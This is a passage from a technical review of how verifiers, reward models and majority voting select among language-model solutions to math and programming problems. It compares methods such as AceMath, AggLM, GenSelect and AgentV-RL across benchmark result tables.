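| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

At the two smaller sizes, the copy trained to solve and the copy trained to verify were about equally good at solving, but the copy trained to verify was better at judging, by 16 points at one size and 11 at the other. This is some of the clearest evidence that a verifier needs more than solving ability. The 7-billion-parameter models support that conclusion much less, because training to solve improved their judging by 4.4 points and training to verify improved it by 5.0. The study includes no larger models, so it cannot show whether the difference disappears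 above that size.

In *Confidence as a Reward*, too, gains in solving problems did not match gains in judging solutions. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on its own correct solutions raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 71.2% to 74.8%, but its RewardMATH score rose only from 27.1% to 28.8%. Two rounds of DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, chosen for the largest differences in confidence, raised RewardMATH accuracy to 38.7%, about the level of the 72-billion-parameter model without this training. MATH500 accuracy after those two rounds was 71.4%, almost the same as before any training.

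A scalar classifier with the same backbone, trained on data from the first of those rounds, scored 6.8% on RewardMATH, below the 10% expected from guessing. A capable backbone therefore does not guarantee a good verifier either. However, this is a single baseline that may have had poor settings, and AceMath-7B-RM, also a scalar model, does far better.

Formal proofs have no final answer to compare. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) pairs correct and incorrect proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Models specialised in writing such proofs judged them poorly. The best of them, Gödel-Prover-V2-32B, preferred the correct proof whichever proof came first on 24.4% of 250 pairs, compared with 35.2% for CompassJudger-14B, a general judge, and 59.8% for Claude Opus 4.5.

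Part of that result has little to do with mathematics, because in a fifth of the pairs the incorrect "proof" contains Python code instead of Lean. CompassJudger got all of these right and the Gödel prover 46%. On the other four kinds of error, both averaged 19%, below the 25% that independent guesses would give. The provers also had trouble with the task itself. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B mostly chose whichever proof it read first, and was right 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second. The benchmark shows that being able to write proofs does not automatically make a model a usable judge, but the general judge was hardly better outside the Python pairs.

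### Solving again or finding the error

A verifier that writes out its check can reach a correct verdict by finding a mistake in the candidate's reasoning, or by solving the problem itself and rejecting any answer that differs from its own. With the second method, it doesn't need to understand any of the candidate's solution except the last line.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that verifiers often write their own reference solution. In 39.1% of cases where a verifier rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, its check contained a mistake in solving the problem. Comparing a solution with a known answer also works very well. When Sun and colleagues supplied the reference answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH pairs rose from 66.8% to 94.1%.

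Suppose a verifier judges only by solving again. Each check accepts a candidate if the verifier happens to reach the same answer, so the average over many checks approaches

r(x, y) = p_V(a | x)

where a is the candidate's answer and p_V is the verifier's own probability of reaching it. Best-of-N then returns whichever available answer the verifier reaches most often. If the verifier is the same model as the generator, this is majority voting at a higher price. In the jacket example, the model reaches $44 on four attempts out of eight, so repeated checks of this kind would favour $44. A verifier that examined the reasoning could reject all four solutions for adding the discounts.

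This would help explain a result from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models on nine benchmarks. Better solvers were more accurate verifiers overall, but they did not improve their own solutions any more than weaker solvers did. They also accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and from models in the same family, as we would expect if those models make the same mistakes. Lu and colleagues suggest that the gains were also small because some models already check their work while solving. They counted phrases that indicate checking and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 1–2% of outputs from Llama 3 models.

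Verifiers do more than solve the problem again and compare answers, because the quality of the candidate's reasoning also affects the verdict. Zhou and colleagues used mathematics problems that every generator had answered incorrectly at least once, yet Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. If the verifier ignored the reasoning, the difference should be smaller, unless it tended to reach the same wrong answers as the stronger generator. Strong models make fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, and the errors they do make are harder to see.

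Some checks fall between the two methods. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) lists solving by an independent route separately from substituting the answer back into the problem. Substitution lets a verifier confirm in one line that x = 3 satisfies x³ − 2x − 21 = 0, since 27 − 6 − 21 = 0, even if it could not have found the root. The verifier does not need to read the candidate's reasoning either.

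Researchers could find out which method a verifier uses by running it with and without the candidate's reasoning. *ODSA* (2026) contains a suitable prompt for the run without reasoning, in which the verifier sees only the problem and the proposed answer, tries to refute the answer, and then solves the problem itself. If hiding the reasoning did not change accuracy, the verifier would have been working from the answer. A loss of accuracy would show that it had used the reasoning, though perhaps only as a hint for solving the problem.

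Solutions in which the answer and the reasoning disagree provide a sharper test:

| Candidate | Verifier that compares answers | Verifier that finds errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | Accepts it if its own answer is right | Accepts it |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | Accepts it if its own answer is right | Rejects it |
| Wrong answer, on a problem the verifier cannot solve | Rejects it for lack of a match, as it would a right answer | Rejects it and identifies the faulty step |

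*PRIME* (2026) includes solutions like those in the middle row, which reach the right answer by coincidence. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) tests whether the verifier can name the first wrong step, which it cannot do by comparing final answers. Best-of-N accuracy alone cannot distinguish between the two methods.

Chen and colleagues' experiment does not settle whether a verifier must be able to solve the problem. Their notation separates a solution's reasoning from its final prediction and suggests that the verifier sees only the prediction during training. If so, the model could judge the prediction only by working on the problem, which would explain why learning to verify also made it a better solver.

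A proof checker has to find errors in the argument. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, which uses a propose-and-check procedure like the one in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. The design relies on the observation that models often fail to locate an error but can correct it once they know where it is. Such a system may detect errors in a proof that it could not have written.

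### Estimates from unmatched backbones

The 5.1-point gap between AceMath-7B-RM and the Skywork model overstates the effect of labels if the AceMath backbone's mathematical ability contributed to it. AceMath's results allow a rough estimate of that contribution. AceMath trained generators from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and their average solving accuracy differed by 9.8 points. The estimate also depends on how much selection accuracy rises with each point of solving accuracy.

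Increasing model size from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised the solving score by 4.7 points and the selection score by 2.1, or 0.45 points of selection per point of solving. At that rate, the backbone would account for 4.5 points of the gap. But in the backbone ablation, two models of the same size differed by 3.9 points in solving and only 0.5 in selection. At that lower rate of 0.12, the backbone would account for 1.2 points of the gap.

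The labels and all the other differences would then account for between 0.6 and 3.9 points. The Skywork model would still score below the majority vote's 65.0% with the smaller backbone correction, at 63.5%, and above it with the larger one, at 66.8%. The larger correction is probably too high because it counts every benefit of a tenfold increase in size as solving ability. The smaller one may be too low because both models in the ablation had the same mathematical pretraining.

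This problem affects estimates of the benefit of written checks less, because the main comparisons used the same backbone for both kinds of verifier. But a benefit measured with one backbone on problems of moderate difficulty may be much larger or smaller with another backbone or on harder problems. If written checks work largely by solving the problem again, they should help most on problems that the backbone can solve in writing but not in a single reading, and help little on those it cannot solve at all. In Zhou and colleagues' results, verification accuracy on hard mathematics problems levelled off at around 65%, even as the verifiers became better solvers.

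## Whether the ranking holds for reasoning models and harder problems

On AceMath-RewardBench in 2024, chat reward models did worse than majority voting and mathematical verifiers did better. The models that generated the solutions did not write a long chain of reasoning first. On solutions from newer reasoning models, the same mathematical verifiers do worse than majority voting.

### AceMath on solutions from a reasoning model

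Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, used the AceMath reward models as baselines on four sets of 30 competition problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The generators were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, whose thinking mode users can switch off. For each problem, the researchers sampled 128 solutions and divided them into 16 groups of eight.

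With thinking on, best-of-8 with AceMath-7B scored below the vote on all four problem sets with both generators. It scored 59.39% against the vote's 67.92% on AIME 2024 with the smaller generator, and 70.89% against 78.70% on AIME 2025 with the larger one. AceMath-72B lost seven of its eight comparisons and won the other by 0.6 points. The table gives averages over the four sets. AggLM-1.7B is Zhao and colleagues' method, and "prompted" means the same approach without training.

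| Selector | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking off | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 7.9% | 33.0% | 57.8% |
| Majority of 8 | 12.4% | 42.4% | 65.3% |
| Best-of-8, AceMath-7B | 14.5% | 37.6% | 57.8% |
| Best-of-8, AceMath-72B | 16.0% | 37.1% | 58.6% |
| Weighted voting, AceMath-7B | 14.8% | 36.6% | 54.9% |
| Weighted voting, AceMath-72B | 15.8% | 36.6% | 56.0% |
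| Prompted Qwen3-1.7B | 18.7% | 41.5% | 65.7% |
| AggLM-1.7B | 19.9% | 46.5% | 68.9% |
| Oracle | 21.9% | 54.7% | 74.1% |

With the generator's thinking off, best-of-8 with the 72-billion-parameter AceMath model recovered 39% of the possible gain over the vote, and the 7-billion-parameter model recovered 23%. They recovered 37% and 20% on AceMath-RewardBench, where most problems were much easier, so difficulty alone did not reduce their share of the gain. When the same generator attempted the same problems with thinking on, the shares fell to −43% and −39%, meaning that both models did worse than the vote.

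Zhao and colleagues suggest that learned scorers help more when the generator's solutions are weak or noisy. This cannot be only because a stronger vote is harder to beat, since AceMath-7B averaged 57.8% on solutions from Qwen3-8B, the same as picking a solution at random.

The weighted-voting results are odd because voting usually makes up for some bad scores. On HMMT 2025 with the smaller generator, weighted voting with AceMath-7B scored 17.7%, below the 22.8% for a single solution. Negative scores could cause this. If four solutions with the same answer score −1 each, their total is −4, so a different answer from one solution scoring −2 would win. Zhao and colleagues say only that they derived the weights from the reward model's scores, so the best-of-8 results are the safer evidence.

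### A model that combines solutions

AggLM-1.7B reads the problem and the eight solutions, reasons about them and writes its own solution instead of scoring them. Its prompt includes a warning that any, all or none of the eight may be correct, so it can return an answer that appears in none of them. The oracle is therefore not a strict ceiling for this method. In one printed example, about the area of a region in a plane, every candidate was wrong and the model worked out the correct answer, 510.

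The researchers trained it as follows:

1. They sampled 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 problems from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on, and divided them into sets of eight.
2. They called a set hard if its majority answer was wrong and easy if it was right.
3. They kept every hard set and added half as many easy ones, which made about 446,000 training examples.
4. They trained another copy of Qwen3-1.7B by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

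The mixture of hard and easy sets made a large difference. The average on solutions from Qwen3-1.7B was 41.5% without training, 41.7% after training on hard sets alone, 43.0% when all the easy sets were kept, and 46.5% with the chosen mixture. When most sets are easy, a model can get most of its reward by repeating the majority answer, and when all of them are hard, it seldom gets any reward.

The trained model beat the vote on all four problem sets with every generator. It led by an average of 4.1 points on the kind of solutions it had trained on and 3.6 points on solutions from Qwen3-8B, which it had not seen in training. The lead was largest when the eight answers varied most. Combining eight solutions took about 3,000 tokens, less than a third of the number needed to generate one new solution. It also beat a vote over 16 solutions on three of the four sets.

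### Comparing solutions with each other

Toshniwal and colleagues tested a simpler form of joint reading in *GenSelect*. They gave QwQ-32B, with no extra training, its own 64 solutions to each of their 256 AIME and HMMT problems in groups of 16, and had it pick the best in each group. It then chose among the four winners, so selecting one of the 64 solutions took five judgements.

| Selector | Accuracy | Share recovered |
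|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 66.8% | −10% |
| Majority of 64 | 68.4% | 0% |
| QwQ checking each solution separately | 69.1% | 4% |
| QwQ comparing solutions | 72.1% | 22% |
| QwQ comparing eight times, then voting | 73.4% | 30% |
| Oracle | 85.2% | 100% |

The scalar verifier again scored below the vote. Checking each solution separately beat the vote by only two problems, while comparing solutions with each other beat it by about nine.

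The advantage over voting also held when each method used 32 model outputs. Writing 16 solutions and running 16 comparisons gave 71.9%, against 68.0% for a vote over 32 solutions. With the stronger DeepSeek-R1-0528, the figures were 87.1% and 84.4%. With eight outputs, however, voting was ahead for that model, 82.8% to 82.4%.

Most of the benefit of reading solutions together must come from comparing them, rather than from showing which final answer is most common. GenSelect's prompt includes an instruction to group the solutions by final answer, which could expose the most common one. But a knockout between pairs also scored 72.1%, even though the model receives only two solutions at a time and so cannot identify the most common answer.

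Comparison helps partly because two different answers cannot both be right, so the judge has to find where the solutions diverge. A judge that sees one solution at a time can approve both. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) reports that judging pairs was 86% accurate on 500 test pairs, while scoring solutions separately was 59% accurate because the judge accepted too many wrong ones.

Separate scores also bunch together at the top of the scale. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had models rate solutions from 1 to 10. In one programming problem with four correct solutions among 16, separate scoring gave twelve of them a 10 and selected a program that was too slow. Their alternative rates two solutions side by side and gives more weight to clear wins. If rᵢ and rⱼ are the two ratings, the weight of the comparison is

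wᵢⱼ = max(|rᵢ − rⱼ| / 9, τ)

where τ is a small minimum that lets close results count a little. A solution's final score is its weighted share of wins:

μᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvᵢⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

where vᵢⱼ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A 9–3 win therefore counts six times as much as a 7–6 win, provided τ is below 1/9. On HMMT 2025, this raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, by 10 points over separate scoring, or three problems out of 30. Singh and colleagues did not compare it with voting on mathematics.

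Comparing solutions in pairs does not always beat voting. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare solutions written by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. A knockout tournament among eight candidates, in which the model was asked five times which solution in each pair was better, picked a correct solution for 95.3% of 150 AIME problems and 49.5% of 93 HMMT problems. Voting over the same candidates scored 96.7% and 50.5%. When each of the five judgements looked at a different aspect, such as edge cases or domain knowledge, the tournament scored 98.0% and 54.8%, a gain over voting of two AIME problems and four HMMT problems.

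Training helps small models compare solutions. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-1.7B to pick a correct solution from sets in which at most half were correct. The same model generated all the training solutions. The table shows averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Generator | Majority of 8 | Selector before training | Selector after training | Oracle |
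|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.0% | 37.9% | 51.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.5% | 60.4% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.2% | 66.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% |

The selector kept its advantage on solutions from two stronger generators, although all three generators belong to one family. It helped much less on code. When choosing among Qwen3-8B's programs, it reached 56.3%, compared with 55.8% for a single program and 67.0% for the oracle. Tests that let faulty programs pass may have made the training labels for code less reliable, but that would not explain this result, because the selector had trained only on mathematics. A selector trained on code did no better than 56.5%.

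### Newer chat reward models

Guan and Du tested a 2025 chat reward model, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, with best-of-8:

| Generator | AIME, vote | AIME, chat model | HMMT, vote | HMMT, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 97.3% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.0% | 68.0% | 26.9% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3% | 24.0% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

No difference is larger than four problems, so the chat model was about level with the vote. That is better than its predecessors did, but the vote was easier to beat in some of these tests. Voting with Qwen3-8B scored only 21.3% on AIME problems from 2022 to 2026, probably because the model ran without its thinking mode. Zhao and colleagues got about 80% on the 2024 and 2025 exams with thinking on. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, there was almost no room for improvement on AIME.

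Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, compared the same chat model with mathematical verifiers on a shared pool of solutions. Their own verifier, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, checks each solution in two passes. The first follows the argument from the premises to the answer, and the second starts from the answer and checks that it meets all the problem's conditions. Both can run short Python programs, and the final score is the average of the two passes' probabilities for a verdict of "True".

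The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B on 15,000 checks that had reached the right verdict. They then used reinforcement learning on another 50,000 samples, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

| Selector | MATH500, N = 32 | MATH500, N = 128 | AIME 2024, N = 32 | AIME 2024, N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (chat) | 54.4% | 53.8% | 30.0% | 36.7% |
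| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (chat) | 54.6% | 55.4% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (scores steps) | 65.2% | 70.2% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted to check | 70.0% | 72.4% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| AgentV-RL, 4B | 73.8% | 79.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |

On MATH500 with 128 candidates, the newer Skywork model trailed a mathematical process reward model of about the same size by 16.4 points. Better chat reward models had therefore not closed the gap on these candidates. The candidates came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model without a thinking mode, so the result provides little evidence about whether the ranking holds for reasoning models.

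The paper's headline result is a 25.2-point lead over the Skywork model. Prompting Qwen3-4B to check solutions, without further training, gave 18.6 points of that lead, and the two-way design and training added the other 6.6. On AIME 2024, the lead over the process reward model at N = 128 was two problems.

Zhang and colleagues did not include majority voting, so the table does not show which of these selectors beat it. They trained their verifier on solutions written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so its test solutions came from a generator used in training, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested AceMath on a generator that was new to it. The verifier also used much more compute than the prompted Qwen3-4B, at about 8,350 tokens per solution compared with 2,560.

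### When to overrule the vote

A selector that replaces the majority answer can correct a mistake or introduce one. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, counted the two separately. If a method corrects R wrong votes and spoils D right ones across N cases, accuracy changes by

ΔA = (R − D) / N

The evaluation used 150 problems from five recent competitions and three open reasoning models: an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Each model answered every problem 16 times. A vote among the 16 answers was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the answers was right in 87.7%. In more than half of the cases where the vote was wrong, there was no correct answer to select.

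These figures leave a selector little margin for error. In every 100 cases, the vote is right in 78.4 and wrong but fixable in 9.3. If the selector overturns 5% of the right votes, it loses 3.9 points, so it has to fix 42% of the fixable cases to break even. On AceMath-RewardBench, where the vote scored 65.0% and the oracle 77.2%, a selector with the same 5% error rate would have had to fix only 26%.

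Ma and Zhang then gathered eight more answers to each problem and replaced the voted answer only if at least k of the eight agreed on a different one. The additional answers came from the same model, from Python programs it wrote, or from one of the other two models. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Source of the eight answers | k = 5 | k = 6 | k = 7 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
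| Same model, more reasoning | +0.74 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, programs | +2.15 | +2.59 | +2.52 | +1.70 |
| Another model | +3.70 | +2.19 | +1.70 | +0.41 |

More reasoning by the same model usually confirmed the vote or produced answers too scattered to change it. Programs did better, and with k = 6 they corrected 2.59 votes per 100 and made no correct vote wrong. However, a program can also compute the wrong thing without raising an error.

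The gains from another model are less useful than they look. With k = 5, Qwen3-30B raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.6%, but a vote over Qwen3-30B's own eight answers scored 84.0% without using any of the DeepSeek model's 16 answers.

Ma and Zhang also tried verification in an earlier version of the experiment. Each model judged its own five most common answers four times. They replaced the answer chosen by vote only when every judgement rejected it and every judgement of one alternative accepted it. This raised accuracy by 0.1 points. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 4.9 points on the test problems but lowered it by 1.1 on the development problems.

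### Why a verifier fails on a new generator

A verifier learns to recognise the mistakes in its training solutions, perhaps from coarse signs, as Cobbe and colleagues suspected. Reasoning models correct many obvious mistakes before they write up an answer. Zhou and colleagues showed in *Variation in Verification* that the errors stronger generators still make are harder to detect, and that verifiers reject more of the correct solutions to harder problems. When a reasoning model works on competition problems, verifiers therefore miss more of its wrong solutions and reject more of its correct ones.

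AceMath's training solutions came from 2024 models, so they would have contained few such hard-to-detect mistakes. Toshniwal and colleagues likewise attribute the poor result of Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B to a mismatch with its training data. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly says that process reward models often do poorly on difficult questions because their training problems were simpler.

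Scoring errors do more damage when there are more candidates. Suppose that one wrong solution in a hundred scores higher than any correct one, so best-of-N selects it whenever it is in the pool. The chance that the pool contains at least one such solution is 4% with four wrong solutions and 27% with 32.

In *AgentV-RL*, increasing the number of candidates on MATH500 from 32 to 128 affected verifiers differently. The accuracy of EurusPRM-Stage1, a process reward model, fell from 38.8% to 33.8%, while the Skywork chat reward model's changed by less than a point and the AgentV-RL verifier's rose by 5.2 points. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which outputs a scalar score without writing any checks, gained 5.0 points, so scalar output alone does not make a verifier less accurate as candidates increase.

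Verifiers with a scalar output can still help on solutions from reasoning models. Combining Montgomery and colleagues' small verifier with the vote gave slightly better results on AIME 2025 than the vote alone. AceMath may have failed because its training data is older, and retraining it on solutions from Qwen3 would test this directly.

Singh and colleagues tested whether a model that compares programs benefits from up-to-date training data. They trained one version on solutions that the starting model wrote in advance, and another on solutions that the model wrote as it improved. The version trained on current solutions did better on all three programming benchmarks. It was also learning to write programs, so some of its lead may come from better candidate programs.

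The selectors that carried over best to new generators wrote out their reasoning and compared several solutions. AggLM-1.7B and the trained GenSelect model both learned from a 1.7-billion-parameter generator and still beat the vote on solutions from Qwen3-8B. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, the generative verifier also beat the scalar one in subjects outside its training data. But written reasoning is not enough on its own, because Ma and Zhang's models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. They did gain from running programs, which can expose calculation errors that a model would repeat when checking its work in writing.
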